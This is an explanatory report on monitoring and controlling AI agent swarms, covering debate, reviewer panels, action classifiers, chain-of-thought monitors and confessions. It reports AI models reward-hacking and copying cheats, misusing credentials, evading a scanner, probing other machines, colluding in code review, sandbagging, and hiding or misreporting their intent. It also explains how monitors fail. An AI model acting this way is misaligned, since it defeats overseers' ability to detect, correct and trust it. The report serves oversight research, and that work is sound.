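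Decomposition suits swarms, which divide their work anyway. But a product can be wrong even if every part passes. The visible tests in SpecBench check features one at a time, and the growing gap between visible and hidden test results comes from code that handles separate features better than combined ones. Checks for malicious intent have the same weakness, as the harmless-looking subtasks of GTG-1002 showed. Decomposition therefore still requires at least one check of the whole, which is the check that was too hard in the first place.

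### A debate over a pull request

Debate is meant to find the important small question without asking all of them. Two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and each is rewarded only for winning. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code, such as a rewrite of an online shop's billing code.

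1. The coding model submits the change and claims that it is correct.
2. The reviewing model names one function and one order, and claims that the function returns the wrong total for that order.
3. The coding model traces the function line by line on that order and defends the total.
4. The reviewing model disputes a single line, which calls a rounding function from an outside library. It claims that the library rounds differently.
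5. The coding model quotes the library's documentation.
6. The reviewing model replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one the shop runs.
7. The judge looks up the version and decides the debate.

A judge who cannot review a whole code change can still check a single fact, such as a version number. If the judge is reliable on such questions, the coding model has an incentive to submit correct code, because a competent opponent will find the weakest point in incorrect code.

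Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 and proved that it lets a judge with limited computing power settle problems far too hard for it to solve alone. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program's run has a million steps and the coding model claims that all of them are correct. The reviewing model picks the half that it claims contains an error, then half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds a single step remains (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million), and the judge checks it. If the run contains an error, an honest reviewer can always pick a half that includes one. If it doesn't, every path ends at a correct step and the honest coder wins.

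### Obfuscated arguments

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error. Real models cannot always find it, so a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent cannot find the false one, even when both debaters know that one part is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues it arose by itself in earlier experiments.

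In an example from number theory, two debaters argue about whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. At least one of these assertions must be false, but the honest debater cannot identify which, so it loses the debate even though the quick test would prove it right. A coding model could likewise split "this release is secure" into a thousand claims about individual modules. A reviewer that is sure the release has a vulnerability but doesn't know where would challenge the wrong module almost every time.

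One earlier solution to obfuscation requires the coding model to write out a complete argument that answers every plausible objection in advance. For a large change, the model would have to document how and why every piece of code works, and debate was supposed to avoid that effort.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but the estimator, Bob, no longer has to find the false one. He only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she says that 90% is too high, she gains 0.9 points when the subclaim turns out false and loses 0.1 when it turns out true. If Bob's 90% is accurate, her gains and losses average out to zero. The debate continues with the subclaim Alice picked. Later rounds carry more weight, and human judgement settles the last one.

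Alice now gains almost nothing from obfuscation, because she cannot exploit an error that she cannot find either. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can only guess which one to attack, and she will probably choose a true one, on which Bob is off by just 10 percentage points. If she repeats this in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold his own on average against any dishonest Alice with only moderately more computing power than she has.

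Their guarantee for an honest Alice is narrower, in a way that matters for software. Her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not change the conclusion much. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of turning out differently, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to such changes. For a majority vote among many studies, two-thirds of which agree, ρ is 4, regardless of the number of studies. For a claim that holds only if all its parts hold, ρ equals the number of parts, so if ten parts each carry a 1% risk, the risk to the conclusion can reach 10%.

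The claim "This code has no security hole" is fragile in this way, since one hole makes it false. Alice can strengthen her case with overlapping tests, so that the verdict does not depend on any single test. If she cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her work even when it is correct, which wastes good code but does not let bad code through.

The amount of computation Bob needs is another obstacle. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round has to split a claim into only a few subclaims. Three of the paper's authors also found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and fixed it by changing the definition of stability. The corrected result applies to idealised players, and it is an open question whether training would lead real models to the strategies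 it describes.

### Weaker judges against stronger models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well oversight works when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They had language models play games in which one side tries to evade the other's oversight. In the backdoor-code game, an attacker receives a short program and adds a backdoor, which makes the program give a wrong answer only on a chosen input. The program must still pass its original tests and avoid the suspicion of an auditor that reads the code.

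The auditors did fairly well, as even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest auditors. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers. Critics might therefore keep up with more capable attackers better than one would expect from the win rates, at least on short programs with crude backdoors. Many of these backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

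Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead on a general ability scale. The scale works like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of games. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of three checks that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time. With the best number of checks, they estimated that oversight would succeed in 10.0% of backdoor games and 51.7% of debates.

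A judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. Both figures also extend fitted lines beyond individual games, and the 10% is much worse than what the auditors achieved in play. The direction of the lines is more informative. In debates over one set of factual questions, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters did not become more persuasive, which is what an overseer would want. On another set, ability made little difference for judges or debaters. None of these debates was about code, so they are only indirect evidence that debate would work for reviewing a pull request.

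### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

An operator whose critic misses too many hacks can add more critics, but they help only to the extent that their errors differ. If three critics each miss 30% of hacks, slightly fewer than Opus 4 missed on ImpossibleBench's project tasks, together they miss 2.7% when their errors are independent and 30% when their errors are identical.

Even reviewers with nothing in common will together miss more than 2.7% of hacks, because some hacks are harder to see than others. If half the hacks are easy to see and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, each reviewer still misses 30% on average. But all three miss 0.1% of the easy hacks and 12.5% of the hard ones, or 6.3% overall.

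The evidence on shared errors is limited and mixed. Ghosh ran the same critic twice over the same 257 runs, and the verdicts could have differed on at most about one run. The second pass must therefore have repeated nearly all the flags on honest runs, so asking one model twice adds almost nothing. Engels and colleagues describe a backdoor that only three of their auditing models detected, which suggests that a sufficiently subtle flaw can escape detection by many different models.

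A reviewer can catch cheating by agents that run on the same model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reviewed code from agents that also ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and approved 1 of 172 cheats. As a worker, the model often committed the same hack that it rejected as a reviewer. But these cheats broke an explicit rule on small puzzles, so the result does not rule out that workers and reviewers on the same model would both miss subtler faults.

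The usual remedy is to draw reviewers from different model families. Families do behave differently. When Vaid showed agents a teammate's accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model in the study became more likely to cheat. Models that behave so differently plausibly also overlook different things, but Vaid, Ghosh, and Engels and colleagues did not measure whether a mixed panel misses fewer hacks than a uniform one. An operator could find out by giving both panels the same known cheats from impossible tasks and counting how many get past every reviewer on each panel.

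### Reviewers that collude

A panel can also fail because some of its members collude. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) includes a simulated code review with four agents. The submitter hides a security hole in a change that it presents as an improvement in speed or readability. Its accomplice posts the first review, which discusses only matters such as names and missing documentation. This review is meant to give the impression that someone has already checked the change carefully, so the accomplice never has to defend the security hole. Two honest reviewers then read the discussion and comment, and all four agents vote.

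Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, ran similar reviews. In 52% of the attempts at collusion, no colluder publicly argued for approving the change before the vote, so a monitor reading the discussion would have found little. These silent attempts may be less dangerous, since in their related exercise with committees, most silent attempts failed and they made up only 19% of the successful ones.

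All of these colluders were following instructions. Agents can also start colluding without being told to, according to Mohsin and Rahman, who cite a 2026 study by Shi, Zhang and Yang of agents that review each other's work. The agents in that study discussed their collusion openly, which made it easy to spot. A simple classifier that considered only which words occurred reached an AUROC of 0.89 in Mohsin and Rahman's analysis of the study's published records. Agents that expect someone to read their messages might be more discreet.

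A dishonest agent may not even need an accomplice. The agent in AISI's test used a second account to vouch for its own malicious code. An operator should therefore assign the reviewers, ideally at random, and verify who they are. Collecting each verdict before the reviewers see one another's comments would stop an accomplice's comments from influencing the others. Neither simulated review tested these precautions, and they don't help if all the reviewers are inclined to approve each other's hacks without communicating.

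Debate faces the same danger. It works because each debater gains from exposing the other, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead. Copies of one model that were trained to collaborate, as OpenAI's were, seem poorly suited to opposing each other.

### Checks inside a working swarm

Researchers have tested few of these methods on swarms. The cheating and detection rates from ImpossibleBench and Ghosh come from agents that worked alone. Engels and colleagues' debates involved two debaters and a judge, and prover-estimator debate is supported only by a theorem. The simulated reviews involved groups, but most of the colluders were assigned that role. Vaid's experiments are the most direct test because they gave impossible tasks and an AI reviewer to teams and networks of agents that could see each other's work. They used 20,111 agents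 in total, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

The agents worked on ImpossibleBench puzzles in which one test was wrong, and their instructions told them not to write special cases. In the team experiments, a shared file showed what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases, compared with 33% for agents in teams in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and did not see the sentence.

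Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. By letting one hack through, the visible tests had also made it an example for other agents to follow.

A reliable critic did not fully solve the problem. In the experiment where the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, every cheat stayed in the shared record, almost always labeled "rejected". Of the 172 agents that then saw one, 59 (about a third) cheated. Even when a cheat was labeled "rejected", its code still showed agents how to make the faulty test pass.

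Timing also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team's chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents with unlabeled submissions, cheating on the first problem reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings.

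These rates probably overstate what an average swarm would do. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a puzzle with one faulty test. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Opus 5.5, for example, refused to copy. But operators can control the order of events whichever model they use. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that the team receive any warnings before it sees that label. The experiments don't show whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop agents from copying it.

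## Monitoring each agent's actions and reasoning

An agent can misbehave on the way to a correct result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model it released in September, describes an example from a simulated coding task. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model searched a running service's settings, found the service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission to take the key. A hidden test of the repaired code would not have revealed this misconduct, which was visible only in the steps the model took.

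### The parts of a monitor

Because a swarm produces so much text, the monitor is usually another language model. The operator gives it some or all of an agent's trajectory and a written question about it. In the notification case, the monitor needs the user's request as well as the commands, since the same commands would be fine if the user had asked for them.

The question given to the monitor has to be specific, or the answers will vary from one run to the next. OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that an agent is acting outside the user's intended instructions, sorts them into 11 categories and assigns a severity level from 0 to 4. Level 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking and the use of the service's key. Level 4 means that the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned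 plan. According to OpenAI, the monitor has assigned level 4 only by mistake or in tests of the monitor.

A monitor that produces a single score mixes how severe a suspected behavior is with how certain the monitor is that it is happening. An operator might reasonably pause an agent over a 20% chance that it is deleting the backups, and ignore a 90% chance that it is exaggerating how well it tested its code. No threshold on a single score will handle both cases sensibly.

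The operator also decides who receives the alarm. An agent that receives it can try a safer method at once, which is convenient when the alarm is false but risky when the agent is determined to misbehave. The user knows best what the agent was supposed to do. A security team is slower and more expensive, but it can stop the work even if the user would have let it continue.

### Before, during or after the act

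A monitor that reviews each tool call before it runs can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for the verdict, and the monitor has to judge each call before the later steps have happened. A trajectory monitor reviews the whole sequence of steps as it grows. It usually doesn't pause the agent, so the agent may do damage before the monitor raises an alarm. An operator can also review a sample of finished runs. This is too late to prevent harm in those runs, but it leaves time to use slow, expensive models or human reviewers, and it can uncover misconduct that a monitor's instructions didn't anticipate.

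Sampling works well on a swarm if many of its agents misbehave. An operator who reads a random 5% of runs has a 5% chance of finding the bad agent if there is only one, but a 64% chance of finding at least one if there are 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). METR's small random sample from the July swarm, for example, was enough to show the reach of the unofficial coordinator.

Judging an agent's sequence of actions matters because harm can build up over steps that a reviewer would rightly allow individually.

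1. The agent reads the settings file to learn how the program starts.
2. It copies the project folder, including the settings, so that it can tidy the copy.
3. It compresses the copy into a single file.
4. It uploads the file to the public download page, as the user asked.

Suppose an agent first reads a settings file that contains the password to the company's database. Its fourth command is an upload that the user requested, and the upload makes the password public. A reviewer who sees only that command sees a requested upload, but a monitor that has read the whole trajectory can connect the upload to the settings file.

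That leak is an accident, but an agent can also do this on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that noticed other systems' private solutions to its problem and tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access credential. The model then arranged its next steps so that the credential never appeared in one piece. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so a monitor that read either could easily have detected the evasion.

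After incidents like this, OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who inspects the run and decides whether it should continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. However, OpenAI did not publish detection rates, and a model does not always repeat its earlier behavior when a situation is replayed.

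One of the misses is a more serious sign of power-seeking than its label suggests. After noticing that a resource had disappeared, an agent began connecting to its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines, and it had no good reason to do any of this. It did no damage, which may explain the low rating, but a severity scale based on damage will tend to underrate the early stages of power-seeking, when an agent has gained access but not yet used it.

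### Reviewing actions in Codex

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI reviews individual actions in Codex. The coding agent works freely inside a sandbox. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website, a second agent approves or denies the request. This reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effect. OpenAI separates the two roles because an agent that is trying to finish a task may treat an approval step as an obstacle.

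In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. It denied 99.3% of actions in three categories of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in something the agent reads. That figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers added more categories, such as destructive deletions, although they considered many of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

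These rates apply only to the actions the reviewer sees, which were 7.2% of the total in the snapshot. OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that there is nothing to review if an operator configures Codex never to ask for approval. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

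### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system that differs in what the reviewer reads. Claude Code lets some actions through without review, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder. A Claude model acting as a classifier checks the rest before they run. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's other text so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the tools' output because it could contain a prompt injection.

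The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested each stage on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real overeager actions and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
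| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 cases) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system tolerable to use by reducing wrong blocks, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. In a swarm of 1,000 agents that each make 50 ordinary tool calls, the full system would wrongly block about 200 calls, compared with 4,250 for the first stage alone. Most wrong blocks cause little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system hands over to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

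The 17% is the most important figure in the table and the least certain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

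An outside stress test found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test put Claude Code through 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action would affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode stopped only 27 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission, a miss rate of 81%. Claude Code never sends some kinds of action to the classifier, but even among the kinds it does send, the miss rate was 70.3%. A model did the labelling, with human checks, and the scenarios deliberately concentrated on doubtful permissions. The result therefore does not refute Anthropic's figure, but it suggests that operators who give agents vague instructions should expect a higher miss rate.

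Human approval is a weak alternative to automated monitoring. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and were at one point asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts rejected only about 5%. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, and nobody could carefully read the prompts of several hundred agents. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

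### When work passes between agents

A reviewer that relies on the user's messages can miss unauthorized actions when agents delegate, because a subagent gets its instructions from the orchestrator instead of the user. If an orchestrator decides on its own to have a subagent delete old customer records, a reviewer that watches only the subagent will see it following instructions.

Anthropic's auto mode therefore runs its classifier both when the orchestrator delegates work and when the subagent finishes. At delegation, the classifier can still compare the instruction with what the user asked for, and it can block the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because a prompt injection may have taken over the subagent partway through. If the classifier flags a problem at this point, auto mode passes the results on with a warning attached.

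The return check is weaker because it runs after the subagent has acted, and its warning goes to the orchestrator, another model under pressure to finish the job. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for either check. Both depend on the work passing through an official handoff, so they would have missed the assignments that agents gave each other on the July message board.

### Trajectory monitors in everyday use

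Action reviewers are better suited to detecting power-seeking than reward hacking. Auto mode's default rules cover much of what counts as power-seeking, including searching for usable credentials, setting up lasting access to a machine and turning off logs. Most of these acts cross a boundary that triggers a review. Hardcoding an answer or rewriting a test usually doesn't, because the agent has permission to edit the files involved, and both Codex and Claude Code normally allow such edits without review.

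These edits are visible to a trajectory monitor if the operator runs it on the agents that make them. Before July 2026, OpenAI was already monitoring its employees' coding agents and many of its training runs. This monitoring did not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking part in an evaluation. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to every internal use of Astra that involves tools, including evaluations and training.

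OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The monitor reads the chain of thought, the actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. If the monitor finds something potentially severe, it can pause or end the conversation, and in some products the user can read an explanation and choose to resume. OpenAI acknowledges that because the monitor runs alongside the agent, harm can occur before it intervenes.

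Coverage depends on how a customer connects to the model. Some requests to OpenAI's API carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor cannot link them into one trajectory or pause the agent behind them. A company that built a swarm on such requests could receive alarms about individual steps, but the monitor would not assess those steps together.

Customers who want to run their own monitors generally receive summaries of the agent's reasoning instead of the original text. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Customers can still log every tool call, but the developer can see much more clearly why the agent made it.

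### The case for reading the reasoning

An agent's actions often don't reveal its motive. A model that deliberately does poor safety research may issue the same commands as one that is bad at it, but the chain of thought may show which it is. An agent may also write down a plan before carrying it out, which gives a monitor a chance to stop the agent.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes early work in which Baker and colleagues used one language model to catch another's reward hacks by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. When Baker and colleagues penalised the monitored model for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model began to hide its intent.

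A model that writes down its hacks can avoid the penalty in two ways. It can give up the hack and lose the reward the hack earns, or keep the hack and stop writing about it. Reinforcement learning often favors the second option because the model keeps the reward. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, and a developer who looks only at the alarms will think the training worked.

OpenAI now regularly tests how much its models' reasoning reveals about their behavior. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposes three kinds of test. In the first, testers change something in the task, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In the second, they give the model problems with few possible solution methods and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In the third, they ask the monitor to predict something they can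 check independently, such as whether the model hacked a coding task.

The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of hacks and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores zero, because it clears none. In these tests, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI has published part of the test suite so that other developers can report comparable results.

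Whether a monitor should see the agent's prose depends on what it has to detect. Anthropic hides that prose from its classifier, having found that adding the agent's messages and the tools' output made the classifier worse at spotting overeager actions. The agent's opinion adds little when the classifier has to decide whether the user authorised a deletion. However, the agent's reasoning may be the best evidence of whether it deliberately cheated. Anthropic describes the two approaches as complementary. An operator could run both monitors and stop the agent if either flags a problem, but this would cause more false alarms.

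### Pressure to hide

A common objection to monitors is that they teach models to conceal what they are doing. The usual answer is to never score the model's reasoning during training, so the model gains no reward directly from making it look cleaner. Developers can still read the reasoning, investigate it and use it to stop a run. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among others, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that monitorability may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their other decisions affect it.

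The rule against grading chains of thought is hard to keep. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some models during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the accident would otherwise have caused.

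Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' reasoning more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misconduct look accidental, and that later models could partly inherit the habit if their training starts from such reasoning. It adds that Anthropic's safety case does not rely much on readable reasoning. Since two leading developers have made this mistake, a policy against it is probably not enough. Training systems should automatically check that no grader receives the reasoning.

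### Astra's reasoning reveals less

A developer that keeps the rule may still lose monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, though not on every test. In impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a hack as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a restriction.

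Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes while it reasons. Testers gave models a problem and a rule for the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words), Astra obeyed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this weakness in earlier models as reassuring, because a model that cannot follow a harmless rule about its reasoning probably cannot disguise a plan either. That argument is much less reassuring for Astra, which can often follow such rules.

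Astra also needs less written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that correspond to 30.9 minutes of work, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. If the estimate is roughly right, a monitor that reads chains of thought will have nothing to check on a growing range of tasks.

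OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training, yet the model's control over its reasoning increased as reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI does not know why. Not rewarding or penalizing a model's reasoning removes one cause of concealment, but evidently a model can become more able to conceal things even without that pressure.

A model can also change what it writes when it knows about the monitor. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy service unrelated to its task. When the instructions did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the instructions said that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks involved no written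 reasoning. A monitor that also read the actions still caught all of them.

The objection about hiding is therefore partly right, but the experiment also suggests that reading the actions together with the reasoning can remedy the problem. OpenAI found the same thing when it told Astra to complete a coding task and secretly sabotage a safeguard. Astra often got past monitors that read only its reasoning, but almost never past a sensitive monitor that read the full trajectory. OpenAI's production monitor did less well, sometimes giving the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team. Unlike the sensitive monitor, it has to limit false alarms across a huge volume of ordinary work.

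Monitoring fails most clearly on deliberate underperformance. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on an internal software benchmark and to avoid detection. The first layer of the production monitor, which read the full trajectory, caught 2.1% of cases. Even when nobody had told the model to avoid detection, this layer caught fewer than half. Failing a task requires no forbidden command, so if the reasoning doesn't mention the intent to fail, a monitor has almost no evidence of it. In a swarm, an agent that underperformed on purpose would look like a weak reviewer or an unlucky bug hunter.

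Longer plans are still hard to hide. OpenAI gave Astra difficult mathematics problems to solve secretly during software work, choosing problems that Astra could solve only by reasoning in writing. A monitor with access to the full trajectory detected the extra work every time. This result is encouraging for detecting long campaigns like the July attack, but less so for detecting hacks that take a single line of code.

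All these evasion tests involved instructions to misbehave. Without them, Astra seems to misbehave less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 real coding tasks in simulation, and its monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. But the monitor judged misconduct by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less, so some of the drop could reflect misconduct that the monitor missed. Flags for credential searching rose even though the total fell.

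Future designs could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning. The safety researchers Fortune consulted were more worried about the precedent, since other companies may take the technique further. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

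### Confessions

An operator can also ask an agent to report its own misconduct. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced confessions, a method for training models to do this. After its answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting misconduct does not reduce the reward for the answer. This is meant to keep models from learning to leave out admissions, which is the risk with final reports like those Ghosh collected.

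Confessions do not reveal misconduct that the model fails to recognise as misconduct. An agent that considers its hack ordinary code organisation may honestly report that it followed the rules. Training also needs a grader that can tell honest reports from dishonest ones, and when it cannot, a false denial may earn the full reward. Confessions are therefore least reliable where the other monitors are also weak.

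Ordinary questioning, without this training, can fail. In a simulated research task set by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. OpenAI says confessions and monitors of internal activations might replace some of what chain-of-thought monitoring may lose.

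In a designed swarm, the orchestrator could require a confession from every subagent before accepting its work. This requirement would remove the reasons that agents in the July attack gave for not alerting a human. An agent could still keep quiet to protect its peers. The orchestrator could also be involved in the misconduct, so the confessions should also go to someone outside the swarm.

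## Monitoring messages and coordination across agents

Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's trajectory monitor mostly judge each agent's run separately. Monitors that check one agent at a time can miss work divided among agents, so a group monitor combines evidence from several agents. It can also detect signs too weak to count against any single agent.

### Pooling weak signs

Suppose a monitor gives every agent a suspicion score, scaled so that well-behaved agents have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The monitor raises an alarm at 3, a score that about one in 740 well-behaved agents would reach by chance if the scores follow a bell curve. If 50 agents each score 1, none of them triggers an alarm, and none should, because about one in six well-behaved agents scores that high.

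Together, the 50 scores are very suspicious. The monitor pools them by adding them up and dividing by the square root of the number of agents, because chance variations partly cancel out in a sum. The result is 50/√50, or about 7.1, which is far above the threshold.

Pooling scores can also hide misconduct by a few agents. If two of 1,200 agents score 3 and the rest average 0, the pooled score is 6/√1,200, or about 0.17. Individual scores of 3 aren't enough to identify misconduct either, since one or two of 1,200 well-behaved agents would reach 3 by chance.

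Pooling only the two suspects gives 6/√2, or about 4.2, but the operator needs a reason to pair them. The 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs, and about eight of those would reach 4.2 by chance. If the operator tests only pairs that have exchanged messages, they will get far fewer false matches. Group monitoring therefore requires data on which agents communicate with each other.

All of this assumes that the scores of well-behaved agents vary independently. Copies of one model working on similar tasks break that assumption, since one confusing instruction can raise all their scores at once. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the pooled score of the 50 agents drops from 7.1 to 2.9, just below the threshold. An operator can account for this correlation by comparing the pooled score with those of earlier, well-behaved swarms.

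Pooling also requires the monitor to keep its scores instead of reducing each one to "safe" or "unsafe". *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) makes this argument about interactions between agents. If an evaluator considers an interaction 60% likely to be beneficial and the system records it as safe, the record omits the 40% risk. A hundred such interactions would all be recorded as safe, although about 40 of them would be harmful.

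### Logging the official channels

In a designed swarm, messages pass through the operator's software, so the operator can record them all. A useful record includes the time, the sender, the recipient, the text, the task, and the earlier message or tool result that prompted it. The platform should supply the sender's identity, because an agent can claim to be someone else. The log has to be stored where the agents cannot edit it.

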